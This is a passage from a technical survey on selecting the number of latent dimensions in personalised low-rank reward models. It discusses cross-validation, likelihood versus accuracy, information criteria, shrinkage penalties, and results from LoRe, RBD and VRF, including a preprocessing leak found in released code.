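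The alternative is to hold out scattered entries and fit the rest with a method that tolerates missing entries. Svante Wold proposed this in 1978, dividing the entries into four to seven groups. Li and Gaynanova (2017), in *A General Framework for Association Analysis of Heterogeneous Data*, do it for binary tables, using a model in which the log-odds have low rank, as in a low-rank reward model. They randomly divide the entries into folds, predict each fold from the others and select the rank with the lowest error. One of their data tables records which of 174 descriptions, such as "calming" or "danceable", listeners gave to 502 songs. The ranks they report imply that this table has five dimensions, three of them shared with measurements of the songs' sound.

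Hiding one label at a time in PReF's augmented data would leave about 49 other simulated users' choices on the same pair, and five-fold cross-validation over labels would leave about 39. This is realistic for a fixed catalogue, but not for a new language model response that no one has judged yet. In the original PRISM data, hiding a label also removes its pair from the training data, so only a model that reads the text can predict the label.

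### Accuracy and likelihood

Suppose three models predict five held-out comparisons. The table gives the probability that each model assigned to the response the user chose.

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Comparison 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Comparison 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Comparison 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Comparison 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
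| Accuracy | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average log loss | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so the lowest average loss means the highest held-out likelihood. K = 5 has the highest accuracy, but K = 2 has the highest likelihood. The model with K = 5 gets one more comparison right, but in the one it gets wrong, it gives the actual choice a probability near 0. Its average loss is higher than 0.69, the loss from giving every response a probability of 0.5.

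This kind of overconfidence is common when K is large relative to n, because weights fitted to a few choices tend to be too large. Rescaling the log-odds sometimes fixes it, but here, multiplying them by 0.3 only lowers the K = 5 model's loss to 0.63, which is still higher than the K = 2 model's.

Accuracy is a reasonable score if the system only has to pick the better of two given responses. But a developer who trains a language model on the reward also needs the sizes of the reward differences to be right, because training balances the reward against other terms, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the differences are too large for one user, training would move that user's responses too far from the original model. Likelihood is the better score for training, because accuracy and ROC AUC stay the same even if all the rewards are ten times too large.

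Li and Gaynanova use a different score, the squared Pearson residual. If the model gives probability p to an outcome coded as 1, and the actual outcome is x, the score is

(x − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

This score, for which lower is better, can favour the wrong probabilities. If a user chooses the first response 90% of the time, a model that predicts 0.9 has an expected score of 1, while one that predicts 0.75 has an expected score of 0.6. The score therefore favours predictions that are too close to 0.5, which could lead to a K that is too small when preferences are strong. The expected log loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probability, 0.9.

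### Differences smaller than the noise

Validation curves are often nearly flat around the best K. A common response is the one-standard-error rule, which selects the smallest K whose average score is within one standard error of the best. Leo Breiman and his co-authors proposed the rule in 1984 for choosing the size of decision trees.

| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.655 | 0.641 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.640 |

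K = 4 has the lowest loss. If its losses in the five folds have a standard deviation of 0.009, the standard error is 0.009/√5, or about 0.004. The rule then accepts any loss up to 0.636 and selects K = 3, because the data don't clearly support the fourth function and a smaller model needs fewer answers from each new user.

The rule can be too cautious because some folds are harder to predict than others, which raises every model's standard error but doesn't affect the comparison between models. Comparing the models within each fold avoids this problem. If K = 4 beats K = 3 by between 0.001 and 0.003 in all five folds, the improvement is probably real, even though it is smaller than the standard error. For a model that serves new people, each fold should contain whole users, because errors in one user's weights affect all of that user's predictions.

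Detecting small improvements takes a lot of data. In the six-direction example with 40 comparisons per user, K = 4 improved the log-likelihood by about 0.0025 per comparison over K = 3. The difference between the two models' log-likelihoods on a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so it takes roughly 35,000 held-out comparisons for the improvement to reach two standard errors. Comparisons from the same user aren't independent, so the number needed is higher. The original PRISM data isn't enough to detect an improvement this small.

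The random starting values also add noise. Eldagla and colleagues found that a different start changed RBD's validation accuracy by about 0.03, while the penalty settings they were comparing, all with K = 8, differed by only about 0.001. If they had run each setting once from a different start, the starting values would mostly have determined which setting scored best, so they used the same starting values for every setting.

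Noise of this size would also hide most differences between values of K. If six candidates were equally good and the standard deviation were 0.03, the highest validation accuracy would overstate the true accuracy by almost four percentage points on average. Averaging over starts reduces the noise slowly. Cutting the standard error from 0.03 to 0.001 takes 900 runs per setting, or 45 hours at the three minutes per fit that Eldagla and colleagues report. Sharing the starting values is harder when K varies, because a larger basis has more of them. The smaller basis could start from the first few functions of the larger one.

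The noise can be smaller. In another experiment, Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to 941 Community Alignment users from ten different starting points, and the test accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.0006. Repeating the fit several times with the same K before comparing different values shows how large a difference in validation scores must be to stand out from the noise.

### LoRe's results and the formatting leak

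Bose and colleagues used a validation set to compare values of K from 2 to 50, both for LoRe and for the number of prototypes in PAL. They left out K = 1, which for LoRe is the pooled reward, so validation could not select a model without personalisation. They fitted the pooled reward separately and compared it with LoRe on the test data. The table gives the average accuracy for seen and unseen users, in per cent.

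| Dataset | Pretrained reward model | Pooled reward | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 58.0 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 71.0 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 56.8 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| PersonalLLM, "very diverse" users | 77.3 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 93.8 |

Bose and colleagues do not report which value of K was selected by validation for any of these datasets, or whether the validation set contained new prompts or new users. The results suggest that LoRe predicts better than one pooled reward but give no evidence about how many functions it needs.

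On PRISM, LoRe scored 71.0% for both seen and unseen users, although each unseen user supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. PAL scored 70.8% for seen users but only 59.0% for unseen ones.

Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code that Bose and colleagues released. The code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected response as a list, so the rejected response kept the list's brackets, quotation marks and commas when it was embedded. A model could therefore identify the winner of every pair from the punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses in the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model. They also discarded the 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response.

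They don't name the dataset for these two figures, but it was almost certainly PRISM. They had to recompute the PRISM embeddings because of the error, and the pretrained model scores 0.590 on PRISM, compared with about 0.64 on Community Alignment.

It is less clear how the error affected the published 71.0%. Eldagla and colleagues write that private correspondence with LoRe's authors attributes the higher published accuracies to this preprocessing problem, so that explanation is second-hand. But the released code gives 98%, not 71%. A pooled reward could also have learned to recognise the brackets, so the leak in this form doesn't explain why LoRe beat the pooled reward by 8.5 percentage points. The published experiments may have used a different version of the code. Until someone reproduces the 71.0% with correctly formatted text, it is weak evidence that PRISM supports several dimensions.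 (Eldagla and colleagues' own comparison of LoRe and RBD across values of K uses the corrected data.)

Cross-validation couldn't have caught the error, because it checks whether patterns in the training data also appear in the held-out data, and the brackets were in both. Testing on new prompts and users wouldn't have helped, since their rejected responses had brackets too. A single function that detects brackets predicts every choice, so the validation curve is nearly flat from K = 1 and the one-standard-error rule selects the smallest candidate. Eldagla and colleagues found that all of LoRe's basis functions converged on this one direction. A developer could easily have taken this as evidence that people's preferences have only one dimension.

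An accuracy of 0.98 should have been a warning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even someone who knew every user's true rewards could predict 98% of choices only if nearly all of those choices were close to certain. Predicting choices from simple features can also reveal shortcuts. On 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count alone predicted 50.8% of choices and character count 49.6%, so length did not reveal which response was chosen. The same test with bracket counts would have exposed the leak.

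A more general test is to swap the chosen and rejected responses at random in the raw data, then prepare the text, fit the model and measure held-out accuracy again. The labels no longer reflect preferences, so accuracy should fall to about 50%. With the faulty code it would stay near 98%, because the code would add brackets to whichever response was now labelled "rejected". The developer has to swap the labels before preparing the text, because if they are swapped after the embeddings are computed, the brackets no longer match the labels, accuracy falls to 50% and the leak goes unnoticed.

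## Penalised likelihood and shrinkage

An information criterion needs only one fit for each K, whereas cross-validation needs several. It uses all the comparisons and adds a penalty for the extra parameters of a larger model. Shrinkage makes the exact K less important, because the developer can fit more functions than are likely to be needed and pull the weights towards an average, so that weak functions have little effect.

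### Counting parameters for BIC

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, is

BIC(K) = −2ℓ_K + d_K ln T,

where ℓ_K is the highest log-likelihood the model reaches with K functions, d_K is its number of free parameters and T is the total number of comparisons. The researcher selects the K with the lowest value. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has the same form but charges 2 for each parameter instead of ln T.

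For a linear basis, d_K is K(D + N − K), as before, with M replacing D if each of M response pairs has its own score. This count subtracts K² because fixing the basis takes K² conditions. Li and Gaynanova, for example, require orthogonal columns in one table, which gives K(K − 1)/2 conditions, and orthogonal columns of length 1 in the other, which gives K(K + 1)/2.

Yu and colleagues count the disagreement part of their consensus-plus-disagreement model in a similar way. With J judges, I responses and disagreement rank r, the tables U and V have r(J + I) entries. Each column of U must sum to zero, and each column of V must sum to zero and be orthogonal to the consensus, which removes 3r. Fixing the basis removes another r², leaving

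r(J + I − r − 3).

In the coding example, with three judges and three answers, a disagreement rank of 1 therefore adds two free parameters, although U and V have six entries in total.

### One function or two

Suppose 200 users each judge the same 50 response pairs, so T = 10,000. A model that gives every response a probability of 0.5 has a −2ℓ of 13,863. In this invented example, one function lowers it to 11,000 and two lower it to 9,900.

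| | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2ℓ | 13,863 | 11,000 | 9,900 |
| Free parameters | 0 | 249 | 496 |
| AIC | 13,863 | 11,498 | 10,892 |
| BIC | 13,863 | 13,293 | 14,468 |

BIC selects K = 1 and AIC selects K = 2. Adding the second function lowers −2ℓ by 1,100, which is less than the BIC penalty for its 247 extra parameters (247 × 9.21, or 2,275) but more than the AIC penalty (247 × 2, or 494).

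Adding a second function would lower −2ℓ even if it captured only noise. For choices close to even, the reduction from noise alone is about (√N + √M)², the square of the largest singular value that noise produces, which is 450 here. By the large-matrix formula for singular values, an improvement of 1,100 corresponds to a signal variance of about a third. A direction improves predictions in this table if its signal variance is above roughly 0.1, so the second function should be included. BIC would include it only if its signal variance were above about 0.8.

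### What "sample size" means

BIC approximates the probability of the data averaged over all possible parameter values. In that approximation, each parameter contributes the logarithm of the number of comparisons that inform it. If the set of parameters is fixed and every comparison informs all of them, this number is T, the total number of comparisons. In a low-rank reward model, only a user's own n comparisons inform that user's weights, and each new user adds K weights.

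In the table of 200 users and 50 pairs, each weight depends on 50 comparisons and each pair's score on 200. A penalty of ln 50 for each weight and ln 200 for each score totals about 1,047 per function, less than half of BIC's penalty. The criterion then favours K = 2 by about 50, so changing only the definition of sample size changes the selected K.

The problem is worse with a wide embedding. LoRe's training data from PRISM had about 2,470 comparisons, so guessing at random gives a −2ℓ of 3,424. A single function with a weight for each user has 4,738 free parameters, which makes the penalty 37,000 under BIC and 9,476 under AIC. Both criteria would select K = 0 even if the function predicted every choice with certainty. Yet a pooled function fitted to these comparisons improved held-out accuracy for unseen users by almost four percentage points. BIC with a raw parameter count is useless at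 this size because it penalises all 4,096 coefficients as if they mattered equally.

### A criterion for large tables

Chen and Li (2020), in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, derive a criterion for tables in which the numbers of people and questions both grow. Their model for yes-or-no answers has the same logistic form as a low-rank reward model, with an added intercept for each question. Their K therefore counts only the patterns beyond the average answer. In the notation used for preferences, they replace BIC's charge with

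K × max(N, M) × ln(T / max(N, M)).

When users outnumber pairs, T/N is n, the average number of comparisons per user, so the penalty is KN ln n. BIC would give the same penalty if it counted only the user weights and used n as the sample size. For 200 users and 50 pairs, the penalty is 782 per function, so the improvement of 1,100 is enough to select K = 2.

Chen and Li prove that the probability of selecting the true K tends to 1 as N and M grow, under these main conditions:

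- The true K is at least 1 and stays fixed, and the weights and scores stay within a fixed bound.
- Answers are independent once the weights and scores are known, and whether a cell has an answer doesn't depend on what the answer is.
- Every cell's chance of having an answer stays above some fixed level. (A more general theorem lets it fall towards zero.)
- The squared singular value of the weakest factor, in the table of log-odds, grows faster than max(N, M) × ln min(N, M).

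The last condition limits how weak a detectable taste can be. Ignoring the improvement from noise, the criterion adds a function only if its signal variance is above about 4 ln(n)/n, whereas a variance above 4/n is enough to improve predictions when the basis is known. AIC matches this lower threshold when the basis is known, because an extra weight per user lowers −2ℓ by about N through noise and by Ts²/4 through signal, while AIC adds a penalty of 2N. A criterion can therefore select the true K in the limit and still leave out functions that would improve predictions with the data at hand.

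The theory also allows very different penalties. *A Latent Variable Approach to Learning High-dimensional Multivariate longitudinal Data* (2024) extends the criterion to repeated measurements of the same people and proves consistency for any penalty per factor whose order of growth is between max(N, M) and NM. For 200 users and 50 pairs, these quantities are 200 and 10,000. BIC's penalty also meets Chen and Li's conditions if the table is well filled and every factor is strong, so the choice between the two criteria matters mainly for tables of ordinary size.

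Chen and Li tested their criterion on simulated tables with three true factors, choosing K from 1 to 5. In some settings the third factor had about a sixth of the variance of the others. The table shows in how many of 100 runs the criterion selected the wrong K.

| People × questions | Third factor | Answers present | Too few | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | equally strong | all | 0 | 47 |
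| 100 × 100 | equally strong | half | 0 | 100 |
| 200 × 200 | equally strong | half | 0 | 94 |
| 300 × 300 | equally strong | half | 0 | 0 |
| 500 × 100 | weaker | all | 10 | 0 |
| 500 × 100 | weaker | half | 98 | 0 |
| 1,000 × 200 | weaker | half | 3 | 0 |

The criterion selected too many factors in square tables and too few in long ones, which Chen and Li attribute to an error bound that ignores the table's shape. By the noise formula, an extra factor fitted to noise improves −2ℓ by about 4N in a square table, but only by about 2.1N when people outnumber questions five to one. The criterion's penalty for an extra factor is 3.9N in both the 100 × 100 and 500 × 100 tables with half their answers present. This is less than the improvement from noise in the square table but nearly twice that in the long table, so the criterion misses the weak factor there.

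If each response pair has only one judge, as in the original PRISM data, M equals T and the penalty, K × M × ln 1, is zero. The criterion then always selects the largest candidate K. The theorem doesn't cover a basis computed from an embedding, which is the only kind that could be fitted to such data.

The criterion did better on real data with few missing answers. Chen and Li applied it to 824 women's answers to 79 questions from Eysenck's personality questionnaire, which psychologists designed to measure three traits. Adding a third factor reduced −2ℓ by 3,800, and adding a fourth reduced it by 2,658. The criterion's penalty is about 3,600 per factor, so it selects three, as cross-validation had in earlier work. BIC with every parameter counted would have a penalty of about 10,000 per factor and select one. AIC would have a penalty of about 1,800 per factor and select five, the largest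 number they considered.

### Selecting the disagreement rank

BIC suits a fixed panel better. Yu and colleagues consider judges who repeatedly compare the same responses, so T grows while the number of parameters stays the same. They prove that BIC then selects the true disagreement rank, which may be zero, with probability tending to 1. They assume a non-zero consensus, stable proportions of comparisons across judges and pairs, and, for each judge, a chain of comparisons linking any two responses. If r is too small, the excess in −2ℓ grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the saving in the penalty, which grows only as ln T. If r is too large, the extra patterns lower −2ℓ by a bounded amount, while the penalty for them keeps growing.

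They also ran a simulation with 50 repetitions, using data generated from the model itself, to measure how often BIC recovered the true rank. They report the results only as a graph and call the experiment a proof of concept.

One experiment tested whether cross-validation adds a disagreement component when none exists. Each run had 3,000 evenly spread comparisons and used five-fold cross-validation to choose r from 0 to 3.

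| How the data arose | Runs selecting r = 0 |
|---|---|
| Judges differ only in sensitivity | 50 of 50 |
| Very small disagreement component | 48 of 50 |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 48 of 50 |
| Planted disagreement of rank 1 | 0 of 50 |

Random errors therefore rarely produced a false dimension, and validation never missed the planted one. But the last row omits how often validation selected 1 rather than 2 or 3, so the experiment tests whether there is any structured disagreement, not how many dimensions it has. The data were probably also much denser than most preference data. In their main simulations, Yu and colleagues used four judges and eight responses, which limits the rank to 3. With 3,000 comparisons, each judge would compare each pair of responses about 27 times.

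When the selected rank is zero, Yu and colleagues suggest checking whether the judges' sensitivities differ at all. They compute a joint 95% confidence region for the sensitivities and see whether it includes the case where all of them equal 1. The region included that case in 49 of 50 runs with a single pooled ranking, 46 with slightly different sensitivities, 45 with random label flips and none with large differences in sensitivity.

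They prefer BIC when the data fit the model well or when there is too little computing power for cross-validation, but they used cross-validation on their own real datasets. They advise reporting the held-out likelihood along with any simplification. They also warn that selecting r = 0 means the data don't support a reproducible component, not that the true disagreement is exactly zero.

### Shrinking instead of dropping

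All of these rules either keep a direction or drop it. Let x be the direction's true contribution to a user's log-odds for a response pair, with mean zero and variance s² across users and pairs. With a known basis, the fitted contribution is x plus an error of variance 4/n. Multiplying the fitted value by a factor a gives an expected squared error of

(1 − a)² s² + a² (4/n).

Keeping the direction means a = 1 and an error of 4/n. Dropping it means a = 0 and an error of s². The best factor is a = s²/(s² + 4/n), and its error is

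s²(4/n) / (s² + 4/n).

Shrinking a direction by the best factor always gives a lower error than keeping it unshrunk, which gives 4/n, or dropping it, which gives s². For s² = 0.12 and n = 40, keeping the direction gives an error of 0.1, dropping it gives 0.12, and multiplying it by the best factor, 0.55, gives 0.055. The relative gain is greatest when s² = 4/n, where keeping and dropping give the same error and shrinkage halves it.

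For the population with six directions, whose signal variances run from 1 down to 0.03, the total errors are as follows.

| Comparisons per user | Best K, no shrinkage | All six, no shrinkage | All six, one common factor | All six, best factor for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 (K = 2) | 2.40 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.49 (K = 4) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.23 (K = 5) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

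Even shrinking every direction by the same factor gives a lower error than the best K without shrinkage, but it is less reliable when K is far too large. If the basis also contained 44 useless functions, the error at n = 40 would rise from 0.46 to 1.41 with a common factor, but would stay at 0.36 with the best factor for each direction. A very large K is therefore safe only if the penalty shrinks weak directions more than strong ones.

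The sum of the best shrinkage factors gives an effective number of dimensions for each user. This number is 2.1 with 10 comparisons, 3.6 with 40 and 4.5 with 100, so a model with K fixed at 6 can still become more flexible as a user answers more questions.

These errors apply when the developer knows both the basis and each direction's signal variance. The variance is easier to estimate than the basis, because it is one number per direction and data from all the seen users help to estimate it. Shrinking a user's weights can't correct errors in the basis functions.

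### Ridge penalties

A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared weights from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to assuming that users' weights come from a normal distribution. Its effect depends on how the basis functions are scaled, because multiplying a function by 10 and dividing its weights by 10 changes no predictions but makes the penalty on those weights 100 times smaller. If the developer scales uncorrelated functions so that users' weights vary equally on each, an ordinary ridge penalty can shrink the weights in every direction by the best factor.

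RBD, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, avoids the scaling problem by penalising the squared length of the reward directions, with separate penalties for the shared direction Vw̄ and the personal deviations Vδ_u. These lengths still depend on the embedding's scale, so a preference that the embedding barely encodes needs large coefficients and is penalised more heavily.

The penalty should also matter less as a user answers more questions, which happens if the developer adds a fixed penalty to the summed log-likelihood. But RBD's published objective averages the log-likelihood over comparisons before adding the fixed penalty. When only a new user's weights are fitted this way, the shrinkage factor is about the same after 5 answers as after 50. The shrinkage can then be too weak for the first few answers or too strong later.

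Eldagla and colleagues tested this kind of fitting on 60 unseen Community Alignment users. The shared direction alone had an accuracy of 0.6664. Fitting personal deviations lowered it by 0.0124 with five comparisons, 0.0114 with ten, 0.0034 with 25 and 0.0053 with 50. These losses are about as large as the variation between seeds. Ideal shrinkage would make adaptation harmless on average, at least in squared error, so too weak a penalty with few comparisons may have contributed to the losses.

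### The nuclear norm

When the basis is also unknown, a penalty can apply to the whole matrix of rewards. The usual choice is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which Lu and Negahban penalise. It equals the smallest value of half the sum of squared weights and squared scores, over all ways of factoring the matrix into weights and scores. Fitting with equal ridge penalties on the weights and scores is therefore the same as penalising the nuclear norm, provided K is at least the rank of the solution.

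When every cell of the data is observed and the noise is equally large in each, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets those below that amount to zero. The table shows this for the earlier example of 100 users and 1,000 response pairs, where noise alone produces singular values up to 41.6. The last column gives the singular value that minimises the squared error, given how far noise has distorted each pattern.

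| Pattern | Without noise | With noise | After subtracting 41.6 | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (shared) | 94.9 | 100.6 | 59.0 | 89.4 |
| Length | 50.6 | 60.8 | 19.2 | 41.4 |
| Formality | 31.6 | 46.9 | 5.3 | 19.2 |

The penalty keeps the formality pattern, which Gavish and Donoho's threshold removes. With the penalty at its best value, including the shrunken pattern lowers formality's part of the squared error by 37%, whereas including it at full strength raises the error. But the penalty subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so it also weakens the shared preference for accuracy by over a third, even though that preference is well estimated. One remedy is to leave the shared direction unpenalised. Another is to use the penalty only to select patterns and then refit them without it.

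Chen and Li point out that the slower error rate for matrices with a limited nuclear norm covers a larger set of matrices, so it doesn't show that the penalty performs worse when the rank really is K. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, usually by cross-validation, but this is a continuous value instead of a whole number of dimensions.

### Learned priors over users

A Bayesian model can learn the average and spread of users' weights from the users in the training data. A new user with no comparisons starts with the average weights, and each comparison they answer moves the estimate away from that average by an amount that depends on how much users vary along each direction. If a direction's estimated variance across users is close to zero, the model hardly personalises along it, even though the basis contains it.

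*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind LoCo-RLHF) combines a learned prior with reward factorisation. In its method, VRF, a neural network turns each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution over a 64-dimensional space. Multiplying these distributions gives one distribution for the user, which narrows as comparisons accumulate. Each of the K basis functions also has a normal distribution in this space. The user's weights on the basis functions are non-negative, sum to one, and are larger for functions whose distributions are closer to the user's in position and spread.

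During training, VRF uses a penalty to pull the users' distributions towards an equal mixture of the K basis distributions. It also makes predictions less confident when the basis functions disagree. Let μ be the weighted average of the K reward differences for a pair and σ² their weighted variance. The model applies the logistic function to μ / √(1 + πσ²/8) instead of to μ.

In the dripping-tap example, Chloe gives equal weight to detail and friendliness. The two reward differences between the friendly walkthrough and the manual extract are −1 and 2, so μ is 0.5 and σ² is 2.25. VRF's formula lowers the probability that she prefers the walkthrough from 0.62 to 0.59. The formula would make the same adjustment even if thousands of comparisons had established that she values detail and friendliness equally, so it partly treats a mixed taste as uncertainty about her taste.

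The ablations show how much the prior contributes. The figures are average accuracies for seen and unseen users, in per cent. The PersonalLLM results use the "very diverse" version of the dataset, and the Reddit TL;DR results use 150 comparisons per seen user.

| | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| No pull towards the prior | 93.3 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
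| One standard normal distribution as the prior | 91.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 92.6 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| Pooled reward | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |

The learned prior adds between 1.0 and 2.1 percentage points. On PersonalLLM and PRISM, shrinking users towards a standard normal distribution was worse than no shrinkage, so shrinkage can do harm if its target doesn't resemble the population. On PRISM, VRF without the adjusted loss did worse than the pooled reward, so the prior alone doesn't explain VRF's advantage.

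VRF also improved the predicted probabilities. On PRISM, the pooled reward had an average log loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time, and VRF reduced it to 0.635. Some of this improvement may come from less confident predictions rather than personalisation, because lowering the pooled model's confidence might also have reduced its loss.

The developer still has to choose K. Lee, Kweon and colleagues tried values of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Accuracy peaked at 8 on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR and at 12 on PRISM, and declined only slightly at higher values. On all three datasets, accuracy was highest with a penalty strength of 0.001 and lower at both zero and 0.1.

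### Community Alignment from K = 1 to K = 20

Eldagla and colleagues compared a penalised and an unpenalised model, RBD and LoRe, with K = 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20. They fitted both from five random seeds to data from 200 English-language Community Alignment users, who had a median of 225 response pairs each. The pretrained reward model had a held-out accuracy of 0.6397.

| | RBD | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
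| Difference from the pretrained model, K = 1 | about +0.030 | −0.004 |
| Difference from the pretrained model, K ≥ 5 | +0.030 | −0.032 |
| Training accuracy | 0.725 | 0.995 |
| Test accuracy | 0.67 | 0.61 |

LoRe almost memorised its training data. With K = 8 it has about 34,000 free parameters, and the training set had roughly 27,000 comparisons. LoRe has an optional penalty that pulls its basis towards the pretrained model's reward direction, but Eldagla and colleagues turned it off because they considered this the most favourable setting for LoRe.

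The gap of 0.062 between RBD and LoRe has been attributed to regularisation rather than to the number of functions. The results for K = 1 support this, because RBD was already about 0.034 ahead when both models had a single function. The other 0.028 appeared when LoRe gained more functions without a penalty. But the two methods also differ in the signs of their weights and in how they are optimised, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Fitting LoRe with its own tuned ridge penalty would be a more direct test.

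Eldagla and colleagues tuned RBD's penalties and learning rate in 33 runs, all with K = 8, and reused the selected values at every K. This keeps the strength of regularisation the same across K, but it doesn't show how well each K could perform with its own tuned penalty. The table illustrates the difference for the population with six directions, giving the total error for users with ten comparisons each when the same shrinkage factor applies to every direction.

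| K | No shrinkage | Factor tuned at K = 1 | Factor tuned at K = 6 | Factor retuned at each K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Without shrinkage, the best K is 2. With weak shrinkage tuned for K = 1, the best K is 3 and larger values look harmful. With strong shrinkage tuned for K = 6, K = 3 and K = 4 are practically tied and larger values seem only slightly worse. Tuning the penalty at one K therefore affects both which K looks best and how much worse the other values look.

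RBD's penalty on personal deviations was strong, with a selected value of 10, the largest in the tuning grid. A penalty that keeps the deviations small leaves nearly the same shared direction at every K, so the curve would be flat even if the penalty were suppressing real differences between users. Eldagla and colleagues checked for this by varying the deviation penalty from 0 to 16. Even with no penalty, the personal terms changed accuracy by only −0.0012, with a standard deviation of 0.0024. This check is better evidence that RBD's extra functions weren't helping than the flat curve is. To choose K for a penalised model, a developer should tune the penalty separately for each candidate K, using the same number of runs, and compare the tuned models on held-out likelihood.

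## Dimensions that selection rules miss

Held-out likelihood is highest for the K that predicts the dataset's comparisons best on average. A dimension that improves this average only slightly can still matter a great deal to some users or once the model is in use.

### One comparison per user

If 1,000 people each choose once between a formal and a casual reply and split evenly, half may always prefer formal replies and half casual ones, or all of them may be indifferent. A pooled reward can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a low-rank model when each person has made only one choice.

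Asking about more pairs doesn't help if each person still answers only once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that if half of the users have weights β and the other half −β, the share choosing the first response is exactly 0.5 for every pair. Cross-validation can't detect the split either, because holding out a user's only choice leaves no data to fit that user's weights. The model then predicts 0.5 for every K, and the smallest candidate scores as well as any other.

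*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that nobody can learn even the average reward from anonymous comparisons when users differ. For example, if 60% of users prefer A by 0.2 and 40% prefer B by 3, A gets about 35% of choices. A gets the same share if everyone prefers B by 0.62, but B's average lead in the mixed population is 1.08.

Asking the same person the same question twice separates the two cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code each choice as 1 or −1 and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in their average answer to a question. They prove that τ equals the covariance between two answers from the same person. It also equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person's two answers differ.

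| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two equal camps, each preferring its reply by 1 | 50% | 39% | 0.21 |
| Two equal camps, completely certain | 50% | 0% | 1 |

In the middle row, about 90 users answering twice would be enough to detect the gap at two standard errors. If each camp preferred its reply by only 0.2, it would take about 40,000 users. Saravanan and colleagues' own guarantee is more conservative. It requires about 15,000 repeated answers and 61,000 single answers to one question to place τ on the correct side of a threshold 0.1 away with 95% confidence. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

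The proof assumes that the two answers are independent once the person's preferences are known. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more certain than they are. A low-rank model avoids much of this problem because the second question can use a different pair of responses, again one formal and one casual. Ten answers per user give 45 pairs of answers, so asking each person a few more questions can reveal a split much sooner than asking many more people one question each.

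### Three options instead of two

A choice among three responses can reveal a split in users' preferences even if each person answers only once. Suppose a formal, a neutral and a casual reply score 1, 0 and −1 on formality, and the probability of choosing each is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Users who are indifferent to formality choose each reply a third of the time. If half of the users have a weight of 1 on formality and half have −1, the neutral reply gets 24.5% of the choices, because it is nobody's favourite, and the other two get 37.8% each. About 110 users would be enough to detect this difference.

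Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Jeremy Fox and his co-authors published in 2012. It covers rewards that are linear in known features of the responses. With infinitely many users answering once each, the choices determine the whole distribution of weights, and therefore the number of dimensions it spans, under four conditions:

- Each choice has at least three options.
- The features can take any values in a region around zero, so the responses vary in every direction.
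- The prompts and responses that users see don't depend on their preferences.
- Very large weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.

The third condition is doubtful for a chat assistant, because people write their own prompts. The features are also essential. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) finds that, when options aren't described by features, choices from varying sets of options only narrow down the distribution of preferences.

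*Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) instead assumes that people imperfectly follow a small number of preferences. Minimising both the number of preferences and the number of choices they fail to explain can then recover the true number of preferences. But if each person chooses only once between the formal and the casual reply, two preferences explain every choice even if everyone is indifferent.

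Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and an algorithm sorted users into types and trained a language model for each type. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Training on large amounts of data with the true types known gave between 71% and 77%, so one three-way choice per user brought the opposed personalities only part of the way to that accuracy.

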